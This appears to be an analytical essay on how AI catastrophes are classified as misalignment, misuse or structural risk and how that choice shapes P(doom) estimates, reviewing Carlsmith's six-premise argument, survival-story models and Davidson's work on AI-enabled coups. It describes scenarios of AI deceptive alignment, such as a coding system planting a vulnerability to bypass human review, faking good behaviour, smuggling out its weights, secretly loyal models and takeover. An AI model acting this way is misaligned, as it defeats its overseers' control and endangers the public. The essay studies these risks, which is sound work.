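# Misalignment, misuse or structural risk: how the classification of AI catastrophes shapes risk estimates

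## The three categories and what a risk estimate includes

Many AI researchers, company heads and forecasters think that AI could lead to a catastrophe, and some of them estimate the probability, but they do not all have the same catastrophe in mind. Some picture an AI system that escapes human control and turns on the people who made it. Others worry at least as much about a terrorist or dictator with an obedient AI system, or about competition between states leading to a war that nobody wanted. So when one person says 10% and another says 2%, they may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or they may be counting different kinds of catastrophe.

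Writers on the subject mostly sort these catastrophes under three headings: misalignment, misuse and structural risk.

### One catastrophe of each kind

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a company that trains a system to write code and rewards it according to how many of its changes go live. The system acquires the goal of getting changes live, which is close to the goal of writing good code but not the same. Once the developers trust the system, they give it more permissions and watch it less, and it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without human review. In the catastrophic version, a powerful system has a long-term goal that nobody meant to give it, behaves well during testing, and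 then disempowers humanity to achieve that goal. Shah and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and it is the risk that worries them most.

Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and the system does what they ask. For example, an amateur who wants to start a pandemic asks how to get hold of a dangerous pathogen and how to release it, and the system gives him instructions for both. Shah and colleagues worry more about biological weapons than chemical, radiological or nuclear ones because attack is so much easier than defence, infections spread by themselves, and a beginner needs comparatively little to get started.

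Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or institutions, with no single actor or system at fault. The standard example, from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), concerns nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after a first attack. AI that is very good at collecting and processing data might let one state track another's submarines and missiles closely enough to destroy them. A state that fears this has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. If nuclear war follows, no AI system has malfunctioned or been misused, and the fighting may not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI would still have raised the risk of the war, though they left open how plausible the scenario is.

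A narrow risk estimate includes only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, while a broad one also includes those from misuse, structural causes or both. The difference between the two estimates isn't fixed, because reducing one risk can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that both misaligned and aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as general as a person's) carry a risk of catastrophe, in the aligned case because humans will misuse it. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though techniques that avoid this are possible in principle. If they are right, good news about alignment should lower a narrow estimate more than a broad one.

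### From accidents and misuse to structure

The threefold division is fairly recent. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, the prevailing approach divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accidents were harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and the standard example was a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, especially with malice, for example by making deepfakes to disrupt politics or using drones as flying bombs.

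Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policymakers then focus on that step, with ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer. They pointed to a well-known but contested account in which European railways helped cause the First World War. On this account, the railways worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

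They test for a structural cause by asking what would happen if one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, behaved better. If the danger would drop a lot, it is right to focus on that agent, as the accident and misuse perspectives do. If the danger would stay about the same, the problem lies in the situation. They suggested that it may be more useful to ask how an avalanche's slope got so steep than which event set the avalanche off.

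Structure also influences AI, as a death in early 2018 illustrates. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

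Is the Uber crash an accident or a structural harm? Both, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell it. They offered structure as a perspective to "complement" the other two, and a perspective can apply to an event that already has a label. Later documents mostly turned it into a third box, which is tidier and loses some of the point. (The AI researcher David Krueger has gone further and objected to the split between accidents and misuse itself.)

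### How official documents divide the field

The DeepMind paper and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) show the current state of the categories. More than 100 experts worked on the report, which reviews the science, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers.

| What happens | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
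| People use AI to do harm | Malicious use | Misuse |
| An AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Misalignment |
| An AI system does harm without knowing it | Malfunctions (reliability) | Mistakes |
| Someone instructs an AI system to undermine human control | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Misuse |
| People lose control gradually by relying on AI | Systemic risks, in part | Structural risks |

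In the right-hand column, Shah and colleagues split the older accident category according to what the system "knows". An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. An AI system is misaligned if it gives its overseers a convincing answer that it has the information to recognise as wrong. They use "knows" very broadly, to include anything in the system or its training from which the system could in principle have predicted the harm, whether or not it could put this into words.

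The two schemes diverge on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues give it its own section, which includes the case of a person who directs an AI system to undermine human control. Shah and colleagues, commenting on the first edition of the same international report, say they would split the topic, putting intentional loss of control under misuse, unintentional loss under misalignment, and gradual, passive loss under structural risk. They group risks by which defences would help, and the defences against a person who wants to set an AI system loose are much like those against a terrorist.

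Both teams warn that their categories overlap and leave things out. This is harmless for their purposes but matters a good deal when estimating probabilities. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That case is both misuse and misalignment, so someone who estimates the risk in each category separately and adds the estimates will count it twice.

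Leaving a risk out of a document's scope doesn't necessarily mean judging it unlikely. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside partly because they think severe harm from them is much less likely. Their reason for setting structural risks aside is unrelated to likelihood. Each one tends to need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user intends *against the intent of the developer*. Taken literally, this excludes a developer that turns its own system against the public, which many people would call the worst kind of misuse. The meaning of "systemic risk" also varies between documents. Bengio and colleagues use it for harm from the widespread deployment of AI across society, while the European Union's AI Act applies it to general-purpose models that pose a risk of large-scale harm, whatever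 the mechanism.

### P(doom) and the four choices inside it

Most public estimates don't separate the categories. They give a single number, P(doom), which is an informal name for someone's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI. There is no agreed definition of that outcome. The term began as insiders' shorthand, but *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes it as suddenly mainstream, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put this at ">10% within the next decade". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found the field of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, describes what came next as a bidding war, with Hinton at 10–20%, Elon Musk at 20% and Anthropic's chief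 executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. People compare these figures as if they all referred to the same outcome.

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King asks people to drop the term because they use it for different events. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence arrives, and he counts about ten more meanings. Depending on the meaning, people should be arguing about whether today's language models can lead to AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or how hard a superintelligence would be to align. Two people who haven't said which event they mean may spend a long time arguing about different questions.

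Anyone who gives a single figure for the risk has decided, knowingly or not, which causes count, how bad the outcome must be, by what date it must happen, and what the estimate is conditional on.

The three categories, misalignment, misuse and structural risk, describe which causes a risk estimate can include. According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, some people use "doom" only for existential risks from misaligned AI. King has seen others extend it to nuclear war and climate change, with no AI involved.

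The widest gap in severity is between outcomes that kill everyone and outcomes that only waste humanity's potential. In *Taboo P(doom)*, Nathan Barnard imagines two people with the same P(doom). One expects AI to kill humans for their atoms. The other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everybody may live very well, but humanity misses out on nearly all of the future's potential value. The second outcome can still count as an existential catastrophe, a term usually used in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) would count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly. A newspaper reader probably would not call that "doom".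 Restricting the term "existential catastrophe" to extinction does not solve the problem. The philosopher Hilary Greaves considers that definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and rejects it, partly because humanity will eventually die out anyway.

Differences in time horizon make risk estimates as hard to compare as differences in severity do. Hubinger's estimate covered a decade, while the philosopher Toby Ord's influential estimates in *The Precipice* covered about a century. King believes the podcaster Lex Fridman means the chance that AI ever kills us. A commenter on King's post observed that someone who thinks language models will never amount to AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to align, can consistently hold a low P(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

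The condition is easiest to see as a product. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(AGI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given AGI by then).

A person who puts the factors at 50% and 30% can truthfully answer "30%" or "15%", depending on how they read the question. "Given AGI" also needs a definition. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a lower bar would change both factors. Estimates also usually leave unstated what people will do about the danger. A second commenter on King's post pointed out that P(doom) might be far lower under effective global regulation than if everyone does nothing, and that the bare number looks like a constant of physics. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly worries that people in the AI industry treat the probability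 as fixed regardless of their own choices.

Comments under both posts suggest that such a loose term survived because early discussions assumed a scenario in which AI improves very fast, one system gains a decisive advantage, and everyone dies soon afterwards. In that scenario, the chance of doom within a few years of AGI is nearly the whole chance of doom, and losing control is nearly the same as dying, so it hardly matters which of them "doom" refers to. The ambiguity became a problem when people began to worry about a wider range of threats.

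*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated model or method supports these estimates, however carefully forecasters define the event. That is a reason to give all of them less weight. Ambiguity about the event is a separate problem that forecasters can reduce. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which specifies the loss and the date in advance. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

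That last figure is well below what Hubinger's estimate implies. If AI kills every human within a decade, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so anyone who gives the first event more than a 10% chance has to give the second at least as much. The project's forecasters give the second less than half that. Unless the two sides disagree greatly about which deaths to attribute to AI, clearer wording will not close this gap, and the gap might well grow if both answered the question about a billion deaths. Bengio and colleagues also attribute the wide spread of expert opinion on loss of control to disagreement about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them, rather than to wording. King and Barnard are surely right that some of the disagreement is about words. How much of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists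 do these four choices create, and how much is left when everyone answers the same question?

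## Counting only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI

The best argument for a narrow estimate is that the catastrophes it counts all happen in much the same way. The estimate can still look like a strange measure of how dangerous a technology is, because it leaves out a terrorist's engineered virus, however many people the virus might kill.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, starts from the idea that power helps with nearly any goal. A system that plans towards an objective will usually get further with more money, more computing power and fewer people able to interfere. If people build very capable systems like this and get their objectives wrong, the systems have a reason to take power from humans and keep it. Carlsmith contrasted this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to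 clean up but does not resist the cleanup. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

Catastrophes caused by misaligned AI also share remedies. According to Carlsmith, people can try to control a system's objectives, its capabilities or the circumstances in which it operates, and progress on any of these should lower the whole estimate. Including misuse would require a separate model of who wants to do harm and what could stop them. Giving an AI system the objectives its user intended does nothing to stop a dictator whose system already has the objectives he intended. Including structural risk would require another model, of rivalry between companies and states.

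### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) AI systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the probabilities gives his estimate for the whole chain.

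| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
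| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He based the 65% for APS systems on his own forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He was unsure about the incentives because companies might be able to do most useful work with collections of specialised tools, none of which plans or understands its situation.

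He found the alignment premise harder to judge. Building a system that would never seek power under any circumstances looked very difficult to him. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, with limits on its abilities and people watching it. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. However, a system might fake good behaviour to get deployed, or a company might release a system it had doubts about because it feared falling behind.

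A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity losing power. Carlsmith expected "warning shots" before that point, such as weaker systems that lie to their developers or break out of test environments, and he thought people might well respond in time, but he didn't rely on their doing so. Climate change is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s. More capable systems might also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch.

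The table shows how disagreeing with Carlsmith changes the risk estimate. Someone who is certain that people will build APS systems by 2070, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, would put the risk at about 8%. If they are also certain that the incentives to build such systems will be strong and that alignment will be difficult, their estimate rises to about 25%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. He had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable. His lowest and highest plausible values for each premise gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The 5% is therefore best read as one careful person's view in 2021, and the doubling a year later is well within the range he had given.

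The figure also leaves out some of the risk from misaligned AI. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the six premises, for example by systems that somebody builds out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He added nothing for AI that empowers the wrong people or for misaligned systems that cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power.

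On severity, though, he counted generously. Nobody has to die in his scenario. It is enough that nearly all humans permanently lose power to systems they never meant to hand it to, which makes his estimate close to a probability of AI takeover by 2070. And although he left out wars and coups, he didn't leave out competition, which pushes people to build and deploy risky systems at several points in the chain. (Competition of this kind is one reason why Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) classes most existential risk from AI as structural.)

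### Arguing over one link at a time

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with claims that researchers can check separately. His condition that a system understands how power would help it corresponds in part to the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Experimenters can look for this knowledge without first settling whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

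Sceptics can be just as specific. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* disputes the claim that superhuman AI will be "goal-directed". Economic pressure may well favour systems that are goal-directed in some sense, but the argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger sense, something like a drive to control everything, and it isn't clear that the same pressure produces that. A reader who finds this convincing can lower the probability that deployed systems seek power on a large scale, which lowers the total in proportion, without changing the forecast of AI progress.

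Carlsmith listed several problems with multiplying the probabilities of premises. People struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. They also hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%. The conclusion can also come true even if one of the premises is false.

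As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent with it. He admitted that the exercise did little to remove the biases. Still, forecasting the catastrophe in one step would involve the same difficulties and make them harder to see.

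### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also built an estimate from premises, but they started from four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity may ban AI research, extremely powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable any that would destroy us.

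They argue that each story has a problem. Even if superintelligence proves impossible, millions of AI systems with human-level abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be enough to destroy humanity. A ban has to hold for thousands of years even though everyone has an interest in breaking it. Powerful systems are likely to come into conflict with humans over resources and human plans to control them. Developers whose oversight gives them reliable control of one system will be tempted to use the safety margin to build a more powerful one.

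Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is again a product:

P(destruction) = P(no scientific barrier) × P(no ban) × P(goals don't protect us) × P(oversight fails),

where each factor assumes that the earlier protections have failed. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, the result is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%, which is 6,561 times as high. Moderate differences of opinion about each protection therefore turn into enormous differences in P(doom). Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% view unreasonably confident and conclude that the risk is significant, "at least 5%". They add that anyone who gives a scientific barrier or a ban an 80% chance between them still needs 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

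They present the focus on survival as a way of shifting the burden of proof, so that optimists have to explain how things go well. It may do that in a debate, but the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. Both methods multiply the chances that successive obstacles to catastrophe fail, so both results depend on how many obstacles the author lists. If each obstacle has a 50% chance of failing, four obstacles give a 6.25% chance of catastrophe and six give about 1.6%.

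The two figures of about 5% are estimates of different events, so they don't confirm each other. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. Carlsmith counts permanent loss of power as a catastrophe, whereas Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, and exclude a future in which AI systems merely hold political control. Their estimate also isn't strictly narrow, because it includes destruction by a terrorist group that misuses AI as well as by a misaligned system. An obedient system used by terrorists would presumably count as a failure of the third protection, since its goals did not keep it from destroying people.

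Their paper also complicates the idea that misalignment has a single family of remedies, because some of the remedies conflict. Relying on oversight would mean watching AI systems closely and disabling the dangerous ones, while relying on alignment would mean treating them as partners so that they have less reason to fight. If survival depends on a ban, preventing a smaller disaster could make a larger one more likely. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

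### Optimists and pessimists who both count narrowly

Some of the best-known people at both the optimistic and pessimistic extremes are talking only about misaligned AI. This suggests that the choice of causes doesn't explain most of the gap between optimists and pessimists. If it did, we would expect pessimists to count many more causes than optimists.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are at the optimistic end. Their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) puts the risk at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering", as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes it in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. (He describes the 1% as a risk of extinction in one place and argues against it as a risk of takeover in another, which are different events if people can survive a takeover. The blogger Matthew Adelstein's 2.6% is another low figure for misaligned AI.)

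Belrose and Pope argue that developers have advantages over AI systems that nobody has over a human being. Developers can inspect and change every number in the system, and they can test it in many simulated environments, resetting its memory each time so that it can't adapt to the tests. If a system were secretly planning murder, Belrose and Pope argue, training would tend to take apart the circuits behind the plan and reuse them for something that improves performance.

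Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so the argument can't hold for every kind of learning system. He expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain and to keep learning as it acts. Test results for such a system would be open to doubt as soon as it learned something new. If future AI is trained much like today's language models, he finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible, along with many of the pessimistic ones. Another critic's *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* questions the simulations themselves, arguing that developers can only theorise about how a system will behave once it sees a real opportunity to subvert humanity, and that they can't retrain it and try again if the theory is wrong. Pope answered that this critic had misunderstood his and Belrose's claim that AI systems are open to inspection.

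These people disagree about how training works and whether test results carry over to the real world, not about what to count. A commenter under Byrnes's post was fairly hopeful about using human-level AI to make later systems safer, but still suggested a risk of around 15% from misalignment in the human-level systems themselves if developers stay on the default path.

Byrnes's other objection matters more for how to read narrow estimates. Even if Belrose and Pope are right that the control problem has an easy technical solution, Byrnes would still expect a takeover, because people might not use the solution. Somebody who badly wants better solar cells, or victory in a war, may decide to build an AI that badly wants the same thing. Others may think it unethical to build AI that has no aspirations of its own, or may simply be curious about what happens. A 1% estimate of the risk that misaligned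 AI takes over therefore has to be justified by how people are likely to behave as well as by how easy AI is to control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stand at the other end. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they hold that the intentions of whoever builds a superintelligence make no difference, because nobody could steer it. This is why misuse drops out of their argument. By definition, misuse requires an AI system that does what its user asks, so the risk of misusing a superintelligence is

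P(misuse catastrophe) = P(someone can steer it) × P(they cause a catastrophe with it, given that they can).

If the first factor is close to zero, so that AI can't be controlled, the builder's intentions hardly matter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need to exclude misuse by definition, because adding it would barely change their estimate. Adding it could change Belrose and Pope's estimate a great deal, because if AI is easy to control, the first factor is close to one and the outcome depends on who controls it and what they want. We can therefore use a pessimist's narrow estimate as a fairly good estimate of the total risk, but we can learn little about the total from an optimist's.

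The argument for leaving out misuse applies only to systems too powerful for anyone to steer. An amateur could steer a weaker system well enough to get reliable instructions for making a pathogen, and people will have such systems before they have a superintelligence, if they ever have one.

### The dictator who loses control

Some catastrophes begin with a person who means harm and end with an AI system that nobody controls. Two commenters on Krueger's post suggested ways to classify them.

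In that discussion, Byrnes classified catastrophes by whether the people who switched the system on wanted the result. If an AGI kills everyone and they didn't want that, he called it an accident, and this report calls it misalignment. He thought the distinction was worth keeping because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone often picture a villain who planned it, even after he has explained many times that he means something else.

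Krueger objected that a known side effect is not an accident. That is a fair complaint about the word "accident", which can make recklessness sound like bad luck. It is a weaker objection to the test, which depends on what people wanted and not on how much they are to blame. A company that releases a system it knows is risky and loses control of it still didn't want the catastrophe.

The test is also useful where the system has the goal its user chose. If someone builds an AI system whose overriding goal is better solar cells, and it takes over the world to make them, Byrnes's test classifies this as misalignment because the user never wanted that result. The test is harder to apply to the few people who, as Byrnes notes elsewhere, want AI to be as capable and independent as possible even if humanity goes extinct, since they accept the result and some of them might welcome it.

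Suppose a would-be dictator builds an AI system to seize power but fails to align it, and the system takes over instead. Rob Bensinger, replying to Byrnes, counts this as an accident, because the dictator's intentions don't matter if he can't direct the system. The outcome would look much like any other loss of control.

Under this rule, if ten would-be dictators build such systems and nine lose control, nine of the resulting catastrophes count as misalignment and one as misuse, although the same ambition lay behind all ten. The harder alignment is, the more of the danger from dictators the narrow estimate includes. This is reasonable for predicting what a catastrophe would look like, but less helpful for deciding how to prevent one, because keeping the technology away from the dictators would have stopped all ten.

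Bensinger still saw some risk from misuse. He thought that if people solved alignment, the risk of global totalitarianism would be small but not negligible. He was more worried that developers with too little moral humility might damage humanity's long-term potential in ways short of totalitarianism.

### Hearing "1%" as "safe"

People may mistake a low estimate of misalignment risk for a low estimate of AI risk as a whole. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk from AI altogether because they find it implausible that an artificial superintelligence would go rogue. In his view, the fundamental danger is the power such systems would confer, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create, and this danger remains even if no system escapes control. He also thinks that much alignment work speeds up progress towards those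 capabilities. If so, the estimate of misalignment risk could fall while the total risk rose.

A defender of narrow estimates can answer that every usable probability leaves things out. Forecasters can't argue productively about an event whose definition keeps changing, and adding misuse to a clearly defined estimate is much easier than separating misalignment from a vague one. Carlsmith made his scope clear near the beginning of his report, where he said that he was examining one specific worry and that there were many other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophe.

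I think that answer works for the report and fails for the number once it leaves the report.

The 5% estimate is in the abstract, but the sentence that excludes AI in the wrong human hands is in a footnote near the end, and people who repeat the figure rarely mention the footnote. Adding "from power-seeking AI by 2070" to the figure would prevent most of the confusion.

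## Counting catastrophes that people bring about with AI

In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. His estimate combines the dangers that the model itself might go wrong, that people or states might misuse it, and that it might cause conflict between them. It includes catastrophes caused by terrorists and dictators, which Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at 3% could accept Amodei's range, as could someone who puts it at 20%.

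In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) separates the dangers more carefully, into five. AI systems might act on aims of their own. People might use obedient systems to cause mass destruction, or to seize power. Even if none of this happens, AI might put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth, or it might change the world so quickly that the side effects are dangerous. A narrow estimate should include only the first danger.

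The argument for a combined figure is that a catastrophe belongs in the estimate if it would not have happened without AI, whoever intended it. A government deciding whether to allow a more powerful model wants to know how much danger the model adds. If an obedient model helps somebody design a deadly virus, the resulting deaths are part of that danger, just as they would be if the model had released the virus against everybody's wishes.

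This test is simple to state and often hard to apply, because it compares the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Some attackers who use AI would have succeeded without it. AI may also prevent catastrophes, for example by speeding up the development of vaccines. The net change in risk,

P(catastrophe in a world with AI) − P(catastrophe in a world without AI),

can therefore be much smaller than the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and it could even be negative. Amodei's range is a probability that things go wrong, with nothing taken off for the disasters that AI might avert.

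### Where an AI-designed pathogen goes

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. According to Fodor's (2020) critical review of the book, about ten of those roughly seventeen percentage points come from unaligned AI (1 in 10) and another three from engineered pandemics (1 in 30). That leaves three or four points for everything else. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) says the rest includes unforeseen risks and the chance of an "unrecoverable dystopia".

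Suppose a terrorist gets a recipe for a new virus from an AI system and releases the virus. The catastrophe involves both AI and an engineered pandemic, but it doesn't fit well under "unaligned AI" because the AI system did what the terrorist asked. The table shows the most natural category for this case and three similar ones.

| What happens | Ord's category | Narrow estimate | "Not without AI" test |
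|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI system releases a virus to disempower humanity | Unaligned AI | Included | Included |
| A terrorist makes a virus that he could not have made without AI | Engineered pandemics | Left out | Included |
| A terrorist uses AI to make a virus that he would have made anyway | Engineered pandemics | Left out | Left out |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule the world permanently | Unrecoverable dystopia | Left out | Included |

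On this reading, Ord's 1 in 10 excludes misuse, so it is not his figure for all AI risk. Evidence that AI is more dangerous can also raise parts of his total that aren't labelled as AI risk. If chatbots turn out to be excellent teachers of virology, for example, his estimate for engineered pandemics should go up.

Widening the definition of AI risk without narrowing the others leads to double counting. For example, a forecaster might accept Ord's numbers but think that AI would make the difference in a third of engineered pandemics, which raises her estimate for AI from 10% to about 11%. If she then adds Ord's full 3% for engineered pandemics, she gets 14% instead of 13%, because she has counted those pandemics twice. If AI made the difference in every engineered pandemic, the same mistake would give her 16%. The mistake is even easier to make when one team estimates the risk from AI, another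 estimates the risk from pandemics, and a third adds up the results.

A difference of one or two percentage points is small given how imprecise these estimates are. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord meant his numbers to show the right order of magnitude and asked readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective. The post also raises the concern that people will anchor on them too strongly anyway.

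The choice matters more when the threshold is lower. A virus that kills a billion people need not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would probably survive it and might recover. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson gives several reasons why a bioweapon is unlikely to kill everyone. People will use AI to develop defences as well as weapons. Hardly anybody wants everyone to die, and the few who do tend to have few resources. Powerful people all have an interest in stopping them, and developers are already testing models for this kind of danger, so there should be some warning before a model that gives serious help becomes widely available.

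Davidson says he hasn't thought about this in depth, and his argument depends a good deal on controlling access, because the small number of people who want to kill everyone is reassuring only if those few can't get the model. He accepts that it might at some point be necessary to stop companies from publishing their most capable models for anyone to download, though he thinks defences might make this unnecessary. If his argument is right, weapons should add a lot to an estimate of mass death but rather little to an estimate of extinction.

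### What a coup needs from other people

Davidson worries more about coups. He ranks them second in importance among the risks from AI, behind AI takeover, and first once he accounts for how few people work on them. Very few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of them will control the most powerful AI systems.

To succeed, a coup has to convince people that it has already won. Davidson takes this idea from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each wants to be on the winning side. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can be enough, because the soldiers who object don't know how many others do.

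But the new rulers still need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Elected leaders who dismantle democracy from within, as in Venezuela, need judges, officials and supporters to go along with each step, and usually have to offer them an ideology that justifies it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation, even in established democracies. They mean AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks like designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. The people most likely to use them for a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the systems.

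A head of state might be able to use AI to stage a coup openly. In the scenario that Davidson describes on the AXRP podcast, tension with China leads the United States to automate its armed forces in a hurry, and the president insists that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as military equipment always has. American soldiers today are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so they would probably refuse to help a president stage a coup, but robots that follow any presidential order would help him. Davidson thinks such obedience would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. The president might be able to seize power without shooting anyone, by ignoring one legal limit after another, using drones to send protesters home, and replacing officials who refuse to cooperate.

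The leaders of an AI company don't have that authority, so they would need to hide what they were doing. They could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users, which Davidson and his co-authors call a secret loyalty, and then wait for governments and armies to adopt it. It might be enough for 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to the company's leaders if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

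Exclusive access to the best models would help either group. A few people could get far better strategic advice than their opponents could, including advice on how to get loyal systems into the army. They might also build their own weapons instead of relying on the army, which Davidson calls "self-built hard power" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

Secret loyalties face serious practical obstacles. Davidson points out that somebody might invent a better test years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the plot. The company would also have to destroy records of the training data and hide the plot from its own employees. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised systems, with contractors and security staff checking the designs, rather than let one general-purpose model control everything. Nobody knows whether a company's model could make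 all of these systems obey its owners.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested another obstacle. A company that finds it can train a model to hide its loyalties should worry that the model is also hiding aims of its own. Davidson wasn't convinced, because he expects secret loyalties to be possible well before a model can deceive its developers unaided. A whole company can coach a model to pass particular tests, whereas a model with its own agenda would have to work out by itself how to pass tests it has never seen. But he accepted that plotters would probably need to spread their model through the armed forces faster than a cautious company would, and that real fear of misalignment might put them off.

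### What a 10% chance of a coup adds

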